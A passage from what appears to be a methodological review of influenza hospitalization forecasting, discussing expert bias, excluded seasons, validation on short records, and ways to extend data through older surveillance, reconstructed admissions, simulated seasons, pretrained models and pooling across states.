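Experts, like statistical models, can rely too heavily on the last few seasons. For *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025) asked 114 public health experts at a forecasting workshop on November 20, 2024, to predict Pennsylvania's peak weekly influenza admissions that season. The experts had five minutes to choose among eight ranges, the highest being above 1,400.

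The peaks of the three previous seasons were 200, 1,299 and 933, but the new season's peak was 4,318. Only about 5 percent of the experts chose the top range, and a simple model that spread its probability around past peaks gave that range a 7 percent probability.

Many of the written explanations referred to recent seasons. One expert wrote, "Prior flu seasons have peaks around 1K in January". Another reasoned from the only two seasons without heavy interference from COVID-19, and a third admitted to being "heavily biased to the most recent season". Others cited vaccination rates, how well the vaccine matched the virus, or the likely level of COVID-19.

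The record-breaking formula gives a 25 percent chance of a new high after three past seasons, or 33 percent for experts who counted only the last two. The top range started slightly above the old record, so its fair probability was a little lower, but still well above 5 percent. One outcome in one state cannot show that the experts are generally overconfident, but their forecast was too narrow for the evidence many of them cited, regardless of how the season turned out.

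The experts' wider knowledge helped elsewhere. The model gave a 21 percent chance to a peak of 200 or less, which would have required a repeat of the weak 2021–22 season, while the experts gave it 3 percent. The experts also gave 25 percent to the correct range for the share of cases due to the H3 subtype, compared with the model's 6 percent.

### Leaving out abnormal seasons

Forecasters often shorten the record further by dropping seasons. Ray and colleagues trained Flusion without 2008–09 and 2009–10, because of the H1N1 pandemic, and without 2020–21 and 2021–22, when COVID-19 suppressed influenza. Delphi dropped 2020–21 and 2021–22 for both influenza and COVID-19. Spreco and colleagues did not update their thresholds with data from the 2009 pandemic.

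The case for leaving out unusual seasons is strong when the record is short. At the start of 2023–24, the hospital series contained three winters, two of which had very little influenza. In most weeks, a climatological median of all three would have come from one of the two weak winters. COVID-19 has the opposite problem, because its waves before the summer of 2022 were large enough to dominate any average.

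Leaving out abnormal seasons can make a model's forecasts worse when the next one arrives. The four seasons that Flusion leaves out make up 14 percent of the 29 in the ILI record. If a model's 95 percent intervals contained 95 percent of outcomes in ordinary seasons and none in abnormal ones, they would contain 82 percent over the whole record. That is a worst case, since a model that follows recent data can partly adjust to an abnormal season. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that Flusion's reliance on ordinary seasons could hurt it in a pandemic, though they take some reassurance from the success of a similar model with COVID-19.

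Nobody can estimate this risk well, because the four seasons came from two events, and two events in 29 years are consistent with a yearly rate between 1 and 23 percent.

Dropping abnormal seasons can also remove the most informative data. In Google's lists of search terms, the weeks from the 2009 pandemic separated searches related to influenza from searches related to winter. A model trained only on winter influenza cannot learn which of its inputs depend on the virus and which depend on the time of year.

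The reason for dropping a season matters too. Forecasters can name causes such as a new virus or a lockdown in advance and watch for the next one. But dropping a season because it was unusually large discards evidence about how large seasons can be. After *n* seasons, the next one has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the largest and a 2/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the second largest. A forecaster who discards the largest season therefore doubles the chance that the next one will exceed every season left in the record.

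Some seasons are hard to classify. The early start of 2022–23, for example, was probably an after-effect of the pandemic. Delphi kept that season. Without it, Delphi would have had only one winter of hospital data for its 2024–25 forecasts.

### Tests that cover too few seasons

A short record makes it hard to tell which method is best. FluSight scored 4,160 forecasts from Delphi in 2024–25, but all of them came from one winter. If two models are equally good, one will beat the other every season for three seasons a quarter of the time, and for six seasons about 3 percent of the time. FluSight has completed five seasons of hospital forecasts, and the ranking of models has changed from season to season. Ray and colleagues list their single season of results as a limitation, although Flusion's lead in 2023–24 was large.

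Developers make the problem worse if they adjust a model using the same seasons they use to score it. After the 2023–24 season, Ray and colleagues reran Flusion in several versions to find out why it had done well. The full design had a relative WIS of 0.622 (lower is better). One component scored 0.600 when trained on data without the corrections for reporting changes, and a combination of two of the three components scored 0.618.

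These reruns help explain the result, which is how Ray and colleagues present them, but they would be a poor basis for choosing next season's model. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the version with the best score will appear 0.046 better than it really is, which is about twice the gap between 0.600 and 0.622.

Yang, Santillana and Kou chose the form of ARGO's penalty on data up to March 2009 and tested the model on later weeks, so the test data did not influence that choice. They still found that 104 weeks of data gave very noisy estimates of the penalty's four possible settings, which is partly why they reduced them to one.

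Testing on revised data can also make models look more accurate than they are, and it affects some models more than others. Using final figures cut the error of Delphi's influenza model by about 20 percent, but Delphi found no significant difference for COVID-19. In the ARGO study, switching from final figures to those first published raised the flat baseline's RMSE from 0.348 to 0.385 percentage points, or 11 percent, but raised ARGO's by only about 3 percent.

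Revisions affect the baseline more because it depends entirely on the latest value, which is the one most likely to change. A test on final data therefore makes recent values look more reliable than they are in real time, and may lead a forecaster to give past seasons too little weight. Revisions are also difficult to correct for. When Delphi replaced the latest figures with estimates of their final values, its influenza forecasts got worse and its COVID-19 forecasts showed no consistent difference.

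### Testing on one season at a time

Developers often test a model by hiding some of the data, fitting the model to the rest and forecasting what they hid. If they hide weeks at random, the test is too easy. A model that has seen the first and third weeks of January can fill in the second without knowing anything about influenza seasons. Leave-one-season-out testing hides a whole season instead:

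1. Remove one season from the record.
2. Fit the model to the others, including any choice of settings.
3. Forecast the missing season week by week, using only the data that would have been available at each date.
4. Repeat for every season and average the scores.

Shemetov and Weber propose testing Delphi's models on seasons left out of training, so that no single season counts too heavily when they choose a model. For example, they could train on the seasons that began in 2022 and 2024 and test on the one that began in 2023. They also suggest adding noise to past data, or shifting it in time, to see whether a model's ranking changes. Flusion also leaves out whole seasons, but does so when fitting. Its main component takes the median of 100 fits, each to a random 70 percent of the seasons.

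Testing a method by leaving out one season at a time gives only three scores when there are three seasons, and these are not fully independent because any two of the fits share training data. Each fit also uses one season fewer than the final model. That matters little with 20 seasons, but with three it removes a third of the record, so a method that needs slightly more data may fail the test.

Testing a model on one past season after training it on all the others lets it learn from later seasons, as in the test by Brooks and colleagues. Training only on earlier seasons avoids this but leaves fewer tests. Four seasons give three tests, and in the first the model is trained on only one winter.

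Developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best average score across past seasons have tuned it to every season in the record. Its score is too good because luck helps decide which version scores best, as it would among ten equally accurate versions. A fair test then requires a season that none of the developers used, which usually means waiting a year.

Testing on a held-out season also cannot show how a model handles a kind of season that the record lacks or that the developers have excluded. Cook and colleagues report that Google's engineers held out one season when they built Google Flu Trends. The model matched it about as well as the seasons used for fitting, which they took as a sign that it was not overfitted. But the held-out season was an ordinary winter, like all the others in the record. The model's dependence on winter searches became visible only when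 influenza spread in the spring of 2009.

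## Ways to lengthen a short record

When the 2023–24 season began, the NHSN series contained one influenza season with an ordinary shape. Forecasters could supplement it with older influenza records, estimates of past admissions, simulated epidemics, or models already trained on other kinds of data. Each option depends on an assumption about how closely the borrowed data resemble the NHSN series. The evidence is strongest for older influenza records, which the top two teams that season both used.

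### Training one model on three records

Ray and colleagues trained Flusion, the most accurate FluSight model of 2023–24, on NHSN admissions, FluSurv-NET and ILI+ together. Because the three records come in different units, they first put them on a common scale:

1. Divide NHSN admissions by population to get a rate per 100,000. The other two records are already rates or percentages.
2. Take the fourth root, so that a 16-fold rise only doubles the value and peak weeks do not dominate the fit.
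3. For each place and record, divide by the 95th percentile and subtract the mean.

The table applies these steps to invented figures for a state of 5 million people.

| Step | NHSN admissions | ILI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value | 400 | 2.5% |
| Rate | 8 per 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Fourth root | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| Divided by the 95th percentile (2.0 and 1.5) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Minus the mean (0.5 for both) | 0.34 | 0.34 |

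The model forecasts how much the scaled value will change from the latest report to the target week. Once the scaling is reversed, a forecast rise of 0.10 is a 57 percent increase in either measure, from 400 admissions to about 630 or from 2.5 percent ILI+ to 3.9 percent. The model can therefore use a rise in doctor visits ten years ago as an example of how hospital admissions might rise now.

Flusion's main component uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts past cases by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the season week is before 21 or whether the latest value is above 0.3, and gives one number to each group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting part of the earlier trees' error. Flusion fits a separate set of trees for each of FluSight's 23 quantile levels to reduce the quantile score. At level 0.9, the trees predict roughly the value that about a tenth of similar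 past cases exceeded.

None of the trees' 114 inputs is a value from the previous year. Apart from facts about the place and the record, the inputs are the forecast horizon, the season week, the number of weeks before or after Christmas, and measures of level, trend and curvature over the last eight weeks. Earlier seasons affect the forecast only as training cases, so no single past season determines it. This avoids the main weakness of lag 52.

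Ray and colleagues counted how often the trees used each input in the model fitted for January 6, 2024. The trees used season week most, followed by population, the latest value, the horizon and the distance from Christmas. The counts show that the model relied on the calendar, but they don't measure how much accuracy it would lose without the two calendar inputs, and the researchers did not test a version without them. An input with many possible values can also have a higher count because it offers more places to split.

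### What Flusion gained from other records and other states

Flusion's real-time forecasts for 2023–24 had a relative WIS of 0.610, compared with 0.731 for the FluSight ensemble. Afterward, Ray and colleagues refitted the boosted trees with parts of the training data removed. The table also includes a simpler component of Flusion, an autoregression with eight weekly lags and a Christmas input.

| Version | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
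|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, all records and places | 0.625 | 53% | 95% |
| Trees, each state trained alone | 0.780 | 33% | 89% |
| Trees, NHSN admissions alone | 0.857 | 36% | 84% |
| Autoregression, NHSN admissions alone | 0.815 | 49% | 92% |
| Flat baseline | 1.000 | 28% | 89% |

Adding the older records to NHSN admissions reduced the trees' WIS by 27 percent, and training on all places together reduced it by 20 percent. Both changes also corrected prediction intervals that had been much too narrow. With NHSN data alone, the median forecast's average error was only 6 percent lower than the flat baseline's. The only complete season in the training data peaked in early December, about three weeks before the 2023–24 peak, so the model's season-week input was probably misleading.

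The autoregression did better than the trees when both had only NHSN data. The autoregression has 24 coefficients shared by all states, so one winter is enough to estimate them roughly. The trees did better only with the longer record. The best model for a long record may therefore not be the best for a short one.

The older records could be useful without being accurate in every respect. FluSurv-NET recorded 8.6 admissions per 100,000 people in 2011–12, while CDC's estimate of the true burden implies 44.9, so Ray and colleagues multiplied that season by 5.2, but 2018–19 by only 1.8. Yet the trees did slightly better without these corrections and with plain ILI in place of ILI+. One likely reason is that multiplying a whole season by a constant changes its height but not its timing or weekly growth rates, which matter most to a model that forecasts changes.

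The reruns removed whole records at a time, so they can't show whether the trees benefited from more winters or from having several measures of influenza.

### Estimating past admissions from ILI

Another approach is to estimate what hospital admissions would have been before the series began. Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations with limited data*, did this for ten earlier seasons. Nine states had both ILI and FluSurv-NET admission rates for those years. The researchers converted each state's ILI to a normal score, which depends only on how a week ranks among the state's other weeks, and fitted one regression to all the data:

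ln(admissions per 100,000 + 1) = 0.483 + 0.590 × (ILI score)

The equation estimates 0.6 admissions per 100,000 for a typical week, with a score of 0, and 4.3 for a week with a score of 2, which about one week in 44 exceeds. The researchers applied it to every state with ILI data, which left out only Florida and Puerto Rico. They then dropped the 2019–20 and 2020–21 seasons, which COVID-19 had distorted most, and moved the estimated series forward by 104 weeks to meet the real one. The combined series has no gap, but a 52-week lag across the join treats 2018–19 as the season before 2021–22.

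The estimates reproduced the timing of the two most recent seasons well but were too low at the peaks, a predictable effect of the method. The regression explains 52 percent of the variation in log admissions, so the fitted values vary only about 72 percent as much as the real ones (the square root of 0.52). Ranking also discards information about extremes, since the highest week in a state's ILI record gets about the same score whether it exceeded the second highest by a little or a lot. The added seasons are therefore better evidence of when influenza peaks than of how high the peaks can be.

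Meyer and colleagues tested the added seasons by fitting an ARIMA model with and without them. The table gives RMSE relative to the flat baseline.

| Horizon | 2022–23, real data only | 2022–23, added seasons | 2023–24, real data only | 2023–24, added seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.21 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| 2 weeks | 1.44 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| 3 weeks | 1.73 | 0.83 | 2.02 | 0.88 |
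| 4 weeks | 1.78 | 0.78 | 2.40 | 0.86 |

The added seasons cut the four-week error by more than half, but this overstates their value because the model without them did worse than a flat baseline that repeats the last number. The model with added seasons had 11 to 22 percent less error than that baseline. In a second comparison, with a vector autoregression (a model that forecasts all states from one another's recent values), the added seasons reduced relative error by 2 to 17 percent. The two versions were scored on slightly different forecasts, so these figures are approximate.

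It is also unclear how the extra years helped the ARIMA model. If the model mainly learned the shape of a normal season, its advantage should grow with the forecast horizon, as it did in 2022–23 but not in 2023–24. The extra data may simply have made the model's weights on the last few weeks more stable.

The team finished fourth in FluSight in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24, when it used boosted trees that it could not have trained on the real data alone. Flusion did better in 2023–24, with an RMSE relative to the flat baseline of between 0.64 and 0.66 at the three longer horizons, compared with the team's 0.95, 0.78 and 0.72. Both used boosted trees and older influenza data, but Flusion trained on the older records directly, which avoids the step that flattens the peaks. The models also differ in their inputs, so this comparison does not show which use of the old data is better. Other papers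 have adopted the reconstruction, including *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), which used it to extend hospital admissions back to 2012.

### Simulated seasons

Forecasters can use epidemic models to simulate as many seasons as they want. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, used simulated seasons to train Influpaint, which treats an influenza season as an image. Each of the 52 columns is a week, each of the 51 rows is a state or the District of Columbia, and each pixel's brightness represents the number of admissions.

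Influpaint is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to a season and the network learns to estimate that noise. If *x*₀ is the original season and ε is pure noise, the season after *t* steps is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × ε

where *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When *a*ₜ is 0.25, for example, the image is half the original plus 0.87 times the noise. To create a new season, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. To make a forecast, the method holds the weeks already observed at their reported values and generates only the rest, a technique called inpainting. Repeating this 512 times gives 512 ways the season could continue, and their spread provides the quantiles.

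The training set has 20 observed seasons, 13 from ILI and 7 from FluSurv-NET, and 1,240 simulated ones. Most of the simulations come from the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, where research teams project how a season might unfold under different assumptions about vaccination and other factors. Lemaitre and Lessler varied the share of observed data by repeating the observed seasons. In a training set of 3,000 images with 30 percent observed data, each observed season appears about 45 times. The table gives total WIS for forecasts of 2023–24 and 2024–25.

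| Training set | Different seasons | Total WIS | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% observed, 70% simulated | 1,260 | 647,816 | |
| 70% observed, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 | 9% worse |
| Observed only | 20 | 707,704 | 9% worse |
| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 | 12% worse |

Twenty real seasons produced better forecasts than 1,240 simulated ones. The simulations come from no more than a dozen models, and trajectories from the same model share its assumptions, so they contain far fewer than 1,240 independent examples. The best mixture of observed and simulated data was clearly better than observed data alone, but the other mixture was only 0.4 percent better. The benefit of adding simulations therefore depended on the proportion. The researchers found the best proportion using the same two seasons for which they report results, so it may not be the best one for the next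 season.

Influpaint's generated seasons were also less synchronized across states than real ones. The average correlation between two states' weekly admissions was 0.65, compared with 0.83 in the real 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons. If 50 equally variable states have a correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.83, their total varies about 12 percent less. A model can therefore produce realistic curves for each state and still understate how far the national total might rise.

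In a retrospective test, Influpaint ranked 5th of 33 models in 2023–24 and 8th of 43 in 2024–25, ahead of the FluSight ensemble both times. The test was easier than real forecasting because it used final data. The 2023–24 test was also easier because some of the training simulations were made for the 2024–25 season, when the teams could already have seen how 2023–24 turned out.

Its real-time results were less consistent. Lemaitre and Lessler report that it ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24, with a relative WIS of 1.10, worse than the flat baseline. In 2024–25, after they improved the method, it ranked first of 36 by average WIS but 11th by relative WIS, at 0.71. The 11th-place rank is fairer because relative WIS accounts for forecasts that teams skipped.

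The intervals in 2024–25 were much too narrow. The 50 percent intervals contained 14.8 percent of outcomes and the 90 percent intervals contained 52.6 percent, compared with 51 and 85 percent in the retrospective test of the same season. The model had changed between the two, but late reporting probably explains part of the gap. Inpainting treats the latest reported week as exact, so if some admissions have not yet been reported, all 512 continuations start from a number that is too low.

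Other researchers use simulations on a larger scale. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a system that combines 12 kinds of population group, such as susceptible or infected people, with more than 20 ways of moving between them, and generates millions of outbreaks. *Reservoir* (2026) is a large simulated dataset for training and testing epidemic models. The main advantage of simulated data over older surveillance data is that it can include epidemics that no influenza record contains, such as a severe wave in September. Modelers must judge how often these epidemics should occur in the training set.

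### Pretrained time-series models

A pretrained model has learned from many time series, often unrelated to disease, before forecasters give it any influenza data. Those series may include thousands of rising, falling and repeating curves, so the model could need fewer influenza seasons. Forecasters can use it as it is or fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own series.

Jafari and colleagues tested 17 neural forecasting models on ILI in ten US regions, using about 20 years of data. The table gives the mean squared error for some of them.

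| Model | Earlier training | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLLM | Text, then fine-tuned on ILI | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| Chronos-T5-base | Many kinds of series, not fine-tuned | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| PatchTST | None | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST | 100,000 series from many fields | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.415 |
| PatchTST | Influenza admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
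| MultiFoundationCore | Combines several models | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

As with road traffic data, pretraining helped PatchTST mainly at longer horizons, and pretraining on three years of admissions helped as much as pretraining on 100,000 unrelated series. Chronos, which converts numbers into tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts words, was competitive one week ahead but had 73 percent more squared error than PatchTST four weeks ahead. It had not been trained on influenza data, and its 52-week input window contained only one past season. MultiFoundationCore, the researchers' own design, did best.

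The test on hospital admissions is closer to the problem forecasters face, because it had only about three years of data. For this test, the researchers added TinyLSTM, a network with only a few recurrent units, which carry information from one week to the next. The table gives the average squared error on standardized data, in thousandths.

| Model | Admissions only | With ILI added |
|---|---|---|
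| TimeLLM | 5.95 | 4.33 |
| PatchTST | 3.61 | 3.43 |
| iTransformer | 3.45 | 3.44 |
| LSTM | 3.29 | 2.69 |
| TinyLSTM | 2.62 | 2.37 |
| MultiFoundationCore | | 2.24 |

With admissions alone, the smallest network, TinyLSTM, had 27 percent less squared error than PatchTST. When ILI was added, only the combined model beat TinyLSTM, by 5 percent. Like Flusion's simple autoregression, TinyLSTM did well because it had few parameters to estimate. However, the test measures only point forecasts, and three years of data leave little more than one season for testing.

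Newer pretrained models may do better than those in this study. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets, including two for US influenza. Two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest median errors, although their advantage was less consistent on small datasets with many zeros. The benchmark's standard setting gives a model 24 past observations, which is less than half a year of weekly data, so their success on weekly series did not depend on data from the previous season.

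*Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model, without any fine-tuning, was competitive with the ensemble of RespiCast, the European forecasting hub, at short horizons and better at longer ones. Older versions of Chronos had much weaker results on ILI. Pretraining may come to replace some of the seasons a new series lacks, but a model cannot learn from general time series how large the next influenza season might be.

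### How much fifty states add

Flusion, Influpaint and the pooled version of Delphi's climatological forecast all use data from many states. The effective sample size formula for weeks of one season also applies to states. If *m* states have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent states. With 50 states and the observed correlation of 0.83, the result is 50 / 41.7, or 1.2. Ten states would already be worth 1.18, so the other 40 add almost nothing.

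Yet training on all places reduced Flusion's error by 20 percent. The correlation of 0.83 arises mostly because admissions rise everywhere in early winter and fall everywhere by spring. That figure is right for estimating the normal level of admissions in January, but a forecasting model mainly estimates how next week's value depends on recent ones. For a regression weight, *r* in the formula should be the correlation between states' inputs multiplied by the correlation between their forecast errors. Neither study reports the correlation between forecast errors, so the table uses two invented values.

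| Quantity to estimate | Correlation used | Worth of 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Normal level for a week of the year | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Weight on a recent value, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.42 | 2.3 |
| Weight on a recent value, errors correlated at 0.1 | 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Size of noise peculiar to each state | 0 | 50 |

Pooling is therefore most useful for learning how noisy the data are and how closely each week's value follows the previous week's. This fits Flusion's results, where the 50 percent intervals from trees trained on single states contained only a third of outcomes. It may also explain why population was the second most used input. Small states have noisier counts, so a model given a state's population can widen or narrow its intervals accordingly.

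States also differ in when their epidemics peak, even within one winter. If admissions in the same week are falling in Nevada and still rising in Maine, a model can separate the effect of the date from that of the recent trend. In a single state's record of one season, each date occurs only once, with one trend, so a model cannot separate the two effects.

Pooling data across places cannot add winters, which a forecaster needs to judge how early or how high the next epidemic could peak. Flusion's reruns also suggest that more winters help. The trees trained on every place, but only on NHSN admissions with one complete winter, had a relative WIS of 0.857. Those trained on one state at a time, with about ten more winters from older records, had a better score of 0.780.
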